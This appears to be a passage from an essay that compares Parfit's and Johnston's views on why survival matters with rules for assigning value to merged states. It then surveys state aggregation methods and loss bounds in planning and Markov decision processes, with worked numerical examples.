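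The news is bad if we judge it by the earlier belief. Parfit writes that ordinary survival is then "about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica", because it never involved the further fact that people feared losing in the Teletransporter.

The Extreme Claim is that if Reductionism is true, people have no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures. Richard Swinburne, who rejects Reductionism, thinks continuity has no value in itself, and that if there were nothing more to survival, people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die. John Perry, who accepts a form of Reductionism, thinks people have a reason to prevent their own future pain, but that unless the pain would interfere with their present projects, it is the same reason they have to prevent a stranger's.

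The Moderate Claim is that psychological continuity and connectedness, such as memories and lasting intentions, do give people a reason for special concern. Parfit thinks both claims are defensible and says he has found no argument that refutes either.

Parfit criticises his own earlier attempts to defend the Moderate Claim. In one, he compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to a daytime moon, which looks faint beside the sun but may be brighter than everything else once the sun has set. Similarly, for the agent with the lamp, a minor term became the most important when the major one disappeared. Parfit now concedes that Swinburne could reject the comparison. On Swinburne's view, continuity matters only when it accompanies the further fact, so it could not become the most important consideration without that fact.

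Another argument compares concern for oneself with concern for one's children, which doesn't depend on any deep fact of identity. A defender of the Extreme Claim can ask why, without such a fact, anyone has a reason for special concern about their children's futures either. The fact that nearly everyone cares about their own future doesn't show that this concern is justified, because evolution would have produced it either way.

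After changing his mind about identity, Parfit cared less about the rest of his own life, but still much more than he would about a stranger's. His attitude thus moved to somewhere between the two old values. He reports this as a psychological effect, not as an argument for a middle value.

### Johnston's reply

Johnston (1992) denies in *Reasons and reductionism* that ordinary concern ever needed a deep further fact. In everyday life, people draw many boundaries that match their practical concerns rather than the basic divisions of nature. If those concerns withstand criticism, he writes, the boundaries are as "deep" as anything ever gets. A person who cares about surviving can therefore learn that survival consists in continuity and go on caring as before.

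The disagreement is about what Johnston calls Parfit's argument from below. Parfit argues that personal identity just consists in certain other facts, and that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. He concludes that identity can't be what matters.

For example, surgeons might replace a patient's brain in a hundred small operations, or remove the whole brain first and then insert all the new parts. On a view that requires the same brain to continue, the first patient lives and the second dies. Parfit replies that the only difference is whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting. Since that can't matter in itself, it can't matter that the second patient counts as having died.

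Johnston argues in the opposite direction, "from above", that because survival matters, whatever it consists in matters too, even if it looks trivial on its own. Kowalczyk (2022) gives a supporting example in *Johnston versus Johnston*. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but have an insulating coat. The coat seems unimportant, but if it marked the difference between pain and no pain, people would conclude that it mattered.

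Johnston also charges that the argument from below leads to nihilism. If every fact just consists in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, then nothing matters. Parfit answers by limiting his argument to cases in which the higher-level fact adds only a description. Someone who knows about a group of trees on a hill learns nothing more about them when told they form a copse. He thinks identity is related to continuity in the same way. But someone who knew how every particle in a body moved could not work out all the facts about the person just by understanding the concepts.

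Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, reports Johnston's rejoinder that reflection on concepts can't establish that persons consist in continuity. Parfit rejected souls partly for lack of evidence, and accepted that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted in their favour. So the link between identity and continuity isn't purely conceptual, and the limited argument doesn't cover it. Hidalgo thinks this rejoinder succeeds against Parfit, and recommends a more radical Buddhist form of Reductionism.

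This dispute doesn't affect the particle case. Once the agent accepts the new model, calling M "A" adds no information, so even Parfit's limited argument applies. But it follows only that M can't be worth more under one description than under the other, which the agent already knew. To find out what M is worth, the agent would have to consider M itself, and it has no attitude to M apart from the old utilities.

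Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, raises a different doubt about Johnston's reply. Even if people may generally trust their ordinary concerns, in some situations they can ask for a justification, which may require a theory of identity. Johnston claims that cases in which one person divides into two have no implications for what people should value in the actual world. *Johnston on fission* (2004) disputes his arguments about such cases.

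### How the positions compare with the rules

Johnston's reply matches the maximum rule and the Extreme Claim matches the minimum rule only for people with something to look forward to. For them, ordinary survival is worth 10 on Johnston's reply and 0 on the Extreme Claim. Suppose instead that someone will be tortured tomorrow. On the old view, surviving to feel the torture is worth −10, and having a mere replacement feel it is worth 0, if we ignore concern for others.

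| Position or rule | Value with a good future (survival 10, replacement 0) | Value with torture (survival −10, replacement 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Claim | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate Claim | up to 10 | as low as −10 |
| Johnston's reply | 10 | −10 |
| Maximum rule | 10 | 0 |
| Minimum rule | 0 | −10 |
| Equal-weight averaging | 5 | −5 |

The Extreme Claim matches the minimum rule in the first case and the maximum rule in the second, and Johnston's reply does the reverse. Both positions give the outcome the value that went with one of the old descriptions, regardless of whether that value is high or low.

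Perry's version of the Extreme Claim is closer to deleting a term. It removes the special concern for oneself and leaves an ordinary concern for anyone's pain. Given that remaining concern, the torture would be worth less than 0, but no less than a stranger's torture. It was bad to let the choice depend on the lamp, but many people would think better of letting it depend on impartial concern, so how badly deletion turns out depends on what else the agent values.

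The Moderate Claim resembles discarding the old utilities and basing the value on something new, because it relies on continuity and connectedness, which both models contain. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit argues that someone may rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, because they have fewer psychological connections to the person who will feel it. No rule that uses only the two old utilities can make that distinction.

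Credence weighting corresponds to an attitude that Parfit describes and rejects. Some people would call an operation risky because the resulting person might not be them. If they gave survival a probability of 0.7, they would value the operation at 7. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit answers a similar fear of the Teletransporter by saying that someone who knows exactly what will happen can't fear that the worse of two outcomes will happen.

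All these positions rely on some difference between survival and replacement. Johnston can appeal to a lifetime of practical concern for survival, and a defender of the Extreme Claim can say that the further fact was the only thing that made survival special. The agent with the boxes can't make either argument, because only the labels, the utilities and the credences ever distinguished A from B.

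## What happens when planning algorithms merge states

Programmers who write planning software often merge states too, but they do it because a detailed model can be too large to solve even when it is accurate. They group similar states and plan with the groups instead. Each group then needs a value, and the usual methods for assigning one are similar to averaging the states' values or taking their maximum or minimum. Researchers have proved theorems about these methods and run them on test problems, which gives some evidence of how they behave when an agent acts on the resulting values.

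### Markov decision processes and state aggregation

The detailed model is usually a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that bisimulation applies to. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. A policy specifies an action for every state. Future rewards are weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards from that state onward. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

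These models grow quickly. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) use the example of an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 by 10 grid, and about 10 million on a 100 by 100 grid.

State aggregation shrinks the model with a map from detailed states to groups, just as f sends A and B to M. The standard method also needs a weighting function ω, which gives each detailed state a weight so that the weights in each group add up to 1. For a group G,

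R(G, a) = the sum of ω(s) × R(s, a), and

T(G′ | G, a) = the sum of ω(s) × (the probability that a leads from s into G′),

where both sums run over the states s in G. If a planner merged A and B in this way and treated their utilities as rewards, M would be worth 10 × ω(A). That is 5 with equal weights and 2 with the agent's prior credences.

### Averages, intervals and games

Schmidt and colleagues compared three ways of building a smaller model from the same groups of states. The weighted-average model gives equal weight to every state in a group. For each transition, the interval model keeps the lowest and highest probability found among the merged states. The game model adds an opponent, who picks the agent's actual state from the merged ones before the agent chooses an action.

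Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.1 from one merged state and never from the other. The average model gives the action a probability of 0.05. The interval model allows any probability from 0 to 0.1, and in the game model the opponent chooses between 0.1 and 0.

The interval and game models each produce a worst-case value, corresponding to the minimum rule, and a best-case value, corresponding to the maximum rule. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true value of every merged state lies between the two. Averaging guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound. In their counterexample, the agent's best chance of reaching its target is 0.6. Merging two of the states lowers this to 0.5 in the average model. If the group also includes the dead end where failed attempts finish, the chance rises to 1, because the agent can then leave the dead end and try again.

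The game model can give a narrower range than the interval model. Suppose state q leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each, while state r leads to X with probability 0.1, to Y with probability 0.1 and to Z with probability 0.8. The agent's chance of success is 1 from X, 0 from Y and 0.5 from Z, so it is 0.5 from both q and r. The game model gives exactly 0.5 when q and r are merged. The interval model limits each probability separately, so its worst case can combine r's 0.1 for X with q's 0.5 for Y and leave 0.4 for Z. This gives 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, although neither state has that combination of probabilities. The best case combines q's 0.5 for X with r's 0.1 for Y, which gives 0.7.

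The test problems included grid worlds, network protocols and a resource scheduler, in versions ranging from about a thousand states to the order of a million. In each, the agent tries to maximise or minimise its probability of reaching certain target states. Schmidt and colleagues grouped states by causes, meaning minimal sets of conditions that guarantee a good or bad result, such as having some battery left at the charging station. Their simplest grouping kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks.

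They measured the gap between the worst-case and best-case values, and how well a policy from the small model performed in the detailed one.

| Model | Gap between worst and best case | Policies in the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | none to measure | near perfect in almost half of the experiments, reasonable in about 35 of 44, but with no limit on how bad they can be |
| Interval | 1 on about half of the benchmarks, so the values ruled nothing out | often similar to the game model's |
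| Game | usually smaller, and often 0 | best overall |

The game model takes more computing than the average model, but finding the causes took the most computing of any step. It required solving the whole detailed model first, and some calculations had not finished after 12 hours. Reusing the causes from a small version of a problem avoided this step for larger versions, but some of the resulting policies were as bad as the worst possible policy.

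These experiments are a weaker test of the rules for M than they first appear, because Schmidt and colleagues never grouped a target state with a non-target state. They therefore averaged where actions lead, not what the states are worth. When A and B turn out to be one state, however, the new model already describes what happens after M, and only M's utility is missing.

### Planners that assume the best

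In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A common way to merge states is to ignore part of each one. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a package that has to get from a left-hand depot to a right-hand depot, where both trucks are parked. The package can be at either depot or in either truck, and each truck can be at either depot, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Ignoring the trucks' positions merges these into four states, one for each place the package can be.

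In the smaller model, a truck is available wherever the package needs one. The plan there has two steps, loading and unloading, while the real plan has four because a truck must also drive to the package and back. The merge makes the task look easier than it is, as the maximum rule would. This does little harm because the planner uses the result only as an estimate to guide its search through the detailed model. An agent that valued M at 10 would have no detailed model to correct its estimate.

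Canonaco and colleagues show that a single set of weights can't always reproduce such a merge. Suppose a group contains states s₁ and s₂, and that one action is possible only in s₁ and another only in s₂. For both actions to work with certainty in the small model, s₁ and s₂ must each have a weight of 1, but the weights in a group have to add up to 1.

One solution is to weight the merged states differently for each action. Another is to take the highest probability and the highest reward among the merged states for each action, which is the maximum rule again. Interval models are the most general methods that Canonaco and colleagues discuss, because they include every model with separate weights for each action, and those include every model with fixed weights.

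A planner can compute this kind of merge directly from a written description of the actions, while the general methods need the full table of transitions and rewards. This works only if an action's effects don't depend on the state. A programmer can always rewrite the actions to meet this condition, but may need a separate copy of every action for every state, which is impractical for problems like Atari games.

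### Loss bounds for similar states

The theory behind these methods mostly concerns how much an agent can lose by planning in the smaller model. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and suppose that two states may merge only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If V*(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from s, and V^π(s) is the value it gets by following the small model's best policy in the detailed model, then

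V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

Averaging can introduce an error of up to ε at each step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ). The small model's estimate may be too high by that much for one action and too low by the same amount for another, so the action with the highest estimate can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

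With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9)² = 2, out of a highest possible value of 10. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than the highest possible value.

The bound holds for any weights, so when the merged states have nearly the same Q-values, it makes little difference how the planner averages them. But the Q-values of A and B are far apart. If we rescale the utilities in the running example to lie between 0 and 1, A and B differ by 1. Even if they lead to the same future rewards, ε is 1 and the bound is 200, which is twenty times the most any agent could lose.

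Abel and colleagues also consider merging states whose rewards differ by at most ε and whose probabilities of entering each group do too. With N states in the detailed model, their bound is

2ε × [1 + γ(N − 1)] / (1 − γ)³.

For four states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 74, which is too large to be useful. According to Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), other researchers later found a mistake in the proof and improved the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This reduces the bound in the example to 7.4.

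Actual losses can be much smaller than these bounds. Abel and colleagues tested merging by similar Q-values on five small problems, with equal weights and γ = 0.95. The highest possible value is then 20, which the bound reaches at ε = 0.025. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the agent lost nothing for ε between 0.02 and 0.025, although the bound allowed a loss of at least 16. Above that range, performance fell sharply because the merges removed information needed to deliver passengers, and the agent got no reward without a delivery. In a random model with 100 states, the losses grew gradually because many different policies were nearly as good as the best one.

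*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends such results with a general theorem that also covers agents that maximise total or average reward without discounting. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends an older bound to merges in which a state can belong partly to several groups. It requires the weights to fit the map from states to groups, and a counterexample shows that without this condition, the small model can be wrong even when ε is 0.

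### How the choice of weights changes the loss

The weights matter when the merged states differ. Suppose the particles carry hidden labels, and a planner merges A and B just to save memory. Whenever it finds one particle in each box, it can keep that arrangement or exchange it for RR, which is worth 3. If the arrangement is A only 10% of the time, keeping it is worth 1 on average. A planner that uses equal weights values it at 5 and keeps it, so it gets 2 less on average than it would from RR. A planner whose weights match the actual frequencies values it at 1 and takes RR.

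Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, proved bounds that favour weights of this kind. These weights come from a policy's invariant distribution, which is the long-run share of time that an agent following the policy spends in each state. In Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, that policy is the one the planner ends up with. TD(0), a standard learning method, leads to the same solutions. It updates its estimates as the agent moves around, so the states the agent visits most have the most influence.

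*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) gives an example in which equal weights contribute to poor performance. The agent rarely visits half of the states, but they count as much as the others, and errors in their values spread to the states that matter more. Weighting the states by how often the agent visits them would reduce this effect.

The weights and the policy depend on each other. Credence weighting had the same problem when the agent's plans for the machine that exchanges the particles changed the value of M. A planner can look for weights and a policy that are consistent with each other, and the detailed model determines how often each state occurs. So Van Roy's result supports something like credence weighting when A and B are different states. If they are one state, the weights have no frequency to match, because M isn't A on some occasions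 and B on others.

### Aggregation without an exact model

In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) studies when merging still works if the agent's current group doesn't determine the probabilities of what happens next. He lets the groups consist of whole histories of actions, observations and rewards. If merged histories have Q-values within ε of each other for every action, the small model's best policy loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in value, the same bound that Abel and colleagues give for Markov decision processes.

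In one of his examples, two states lead to different futures but have the same value. With γ = 0.5, one state gives a reward of 1/6 and then leads with equal probability to a state worth 4/3 or one worth 2/3. Its value is 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3. The other gives no reward but always leads to a state worth 4/3, so its value is 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3 as well. A bisimulation would keep the two states apart, but a planner can merge them without losing anything.

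Hutter also considers a weaker condition, under which merged histories share the same best action and their highest achievable values differ by at most ε. The small model's values are then within 3ε / (1 − γ)² of the true ones, a bound that equals 3 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If ε is 0, the small model's best policy is also optimal in the original environment. Hutter leaves open whether the policy's loss has a similar bound when ε is greater than 0.

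His counterexample shows that sharing a best action is not enough without similar values. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β. The discount factor is 0, so the agent cares only about its next reward.

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, with equal probability |

The agent should choose α in both states. Suppose the planner merges the states and weights them by how often each would occur if the agent always took the action being valued. An agent that always chose α would always be in state 0, so α is worth 1/6. An agent that always chose β would spend half its time in each state, so β is worth (0 + 1/2) / 2 = 1/4. The planner therefore chooses β, the worse action in both states.

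The mistake comes from using different weights for the two actions. This gives β credit for leading to state 1 more often, although the agent doesn't care about anything after its next reward. If state 1 had the same weight w for both actions, α would be worth 1/6 + 5w/6 and β would be worth w/2, so α would be worth more whatever w was. An agent could make the same mistake if it valued M using a separate credence in A for each action.

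In principle, the reduction can be enormous. If k is the number of actions and ε′ is the largest loss the agent will accept, Hutter proves that a small model never needs more than

[3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³)]ᵏ

states, however large the environment is. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the limit is 9 million. The catch is that his construction groups histories by their Q-values, and an agent that already knew those would have no need to plan.

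The merge in the running example meets neither of Hutter's conditions. If the agent could have exchanged its state for LL, it would have stayed in A but left B, so A and B differed in both value and best action.

### Scoring a merge without a detailed model

All of these results compare the small model with a detailed one in which the merged states really differ. The detailed model gives the true value that the intervals contain and the policy the agent should have followed. It also lets a planner undo a bad merge. For example, the algorithm in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) splits or merges groups as it learns, depending on how much performance it estimates the grouping loses.

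After a true merge, the only model that separates A from B is the one the agent has rejected. The agent could still use that model to score the rules, but the result would again depend on how it measured error. With squared error, 5 scores best if A and B count equally, and 2 scores best if the agent weights them by its old credences. An agent can use the bounds and experiments to spot mistakes, such as using different weights for different actions, but not to determine the value of M.
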